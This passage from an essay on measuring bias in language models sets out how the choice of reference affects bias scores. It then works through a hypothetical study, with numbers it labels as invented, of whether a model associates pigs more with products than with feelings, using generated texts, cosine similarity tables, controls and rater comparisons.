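Suppose a model associates the word "slaughter" with chickens at a strength of 0.30 and with dogs at 0.10, so the shares are 0.75 and 0.25. If the reference is equal treatment, 0.5 and 0.5, the bias is 0.50, and the model links chickens with slaughter too strongly. If the reference is the actual numbers of animals slaughtered, perhaps 0.99 and 0.01, the bias is 0.48, and the model links them too weakly. Most tests also depend on a choice of reference but leave it unstated.

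This measure still misses associations that the groups share, because dividing by the total removes their overall strength. For two groups, strengths of 0.30 and 0.30 give the same shares as 0.03 and 0.03. With a single group, the share is always 1.

Bommasani and Liang also propose eight criteria, taken from the social sciences, that a measure should satisfy before anyone trusts it. For example, the calculation should match the definition. The measure should give sensible results in obvious cases, which they checked with professions that are heavily male or female. It should also predict something outside the test. Their measure for word embeddings correlated strongly with employment trends in the United States, while some older measures were uncorrelated or correlated in the wrong direction.

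A new category often lacks such outside data, but animals have it. A researcher could check whether a model associates a species more strongly with slaughter when people kill more of that species for food. A match would show that the measure detects real associations, but not that those associations are contemptuous.

### A worked design

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model treats pigs as products. The numbers that follow are invented. The researcher first writes down, as a reference, that the model should link pigs with feelings about as strongly as it does dogs, because the two have similar capacities for fear and attachment. Someone who rejects this reference can still use the numbers.

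The words come from the model's own writing. The researcher has it write 1,000 short texts on a day in the life of a pig, and as many for cows and for dogs. One half of the texts serves to find words and the other half to count them, so that chance patterns in the first half don't count as findings. From the first half, two readers compile a list of 30 words for feelings, such as "afraid" and "curious", and a list of 30 for products, such as "yield" and "stock". They leave out "pork" and "livestock", which would raise the score by definition, as "backward caste" did in the Hindi test. The second half gives these results:

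| Share of texts that mention | Pigs | Cows | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The animal's feelings | 14% | 16% | 71% |
| Its sale or slaughter | 38% | 41% | 1% |

Next, the researcher measures each group's average cosine with both lists. The groups include people and tools because the question is whether pigs are closer to living beings or to things.

| Group | Feelings | Products | Products minus feelings | Double difference, pigs minus this group |
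|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 0.14 | 0.34 | 0.20 | |
| Cows | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Dogs | 0.30 | 0.12 | −0.18 | 0.38 |
| People | 0.36 | 0.09 | −0.27 | 0.47 |
| Tools | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.25 | −0.05 |

The row for pigs and any other row contain the four cells of an ordinary test. The difference between pigs and cows is zero because both animals are strongly linked with products. Pigs differ from dogs because they are 0.16 further from feelings and 0.22 closer to products. The small difference between pigs and tools is the most telling result, although in an ordinary test a score near zero would look like the absence of bias.

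The researcher then ranks "pig" against many other words. Among 1,000 common nouns, it is the 6th closest to the product words and the 370th closest to the feeling words. Among 80 animal names, it is 7th closest to the product words and 71st closest to the feeling words. Its link with feelings is therefore ordinary for a noun but weak for an animal, which the ranking among nouns would not have shown on its own.

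Each instrument also needs a positive control. English speakers call donkeys stubborn more often than they do horses, and the model has very likely learned this. The test detects this association, with a double difference of 0.09 (p = 0.004), so it can detect associations much weaker than the difference between pigs and dogs. To check that the test doesn't also show a difference where there should be none, the researcher splits the words for pigs into two random halves and gets a difference of −0.01. To check the readers, the researcher adds 50 texts that mention slaughter only indirectly, and the readers notice the mention in 46 of them. If the model's embeddings are private, the researcher has to rely on the texts and rankings by prompt instead of cosines, asking about one animal at a time and allowing the model to decline.

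None of this shows that the links are harmful, and raters may see nothing wrong with them. The researcher therefore takes 200 sentences from the texts about pigs and gives one group of raters the originals and another group the same sentences with "dog" in place of "pig". The first group calls 9% of them demeaning, and the second calls 54% demeaning. The sentences are otherwise identical, so the gap comes from what the raters think of the two animals. This doesn't show which group is right, but it means the first group's 9% can't be treated as a neutral judgment.

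Last, the researcher tests the model's behaviour by sending it 400 requests for advice about an injured animal, changing only the species. The model recommends pain relief for 48% of pigs, 50% of cows and 95% of dogs. Its weak association of pigs and cows with feelings is matched by a difference in advice that an owner might act on. If the figures had been 94%, 95% and 95%, the associations would be just as real, but there would be no sign that they affect this kind of advice.
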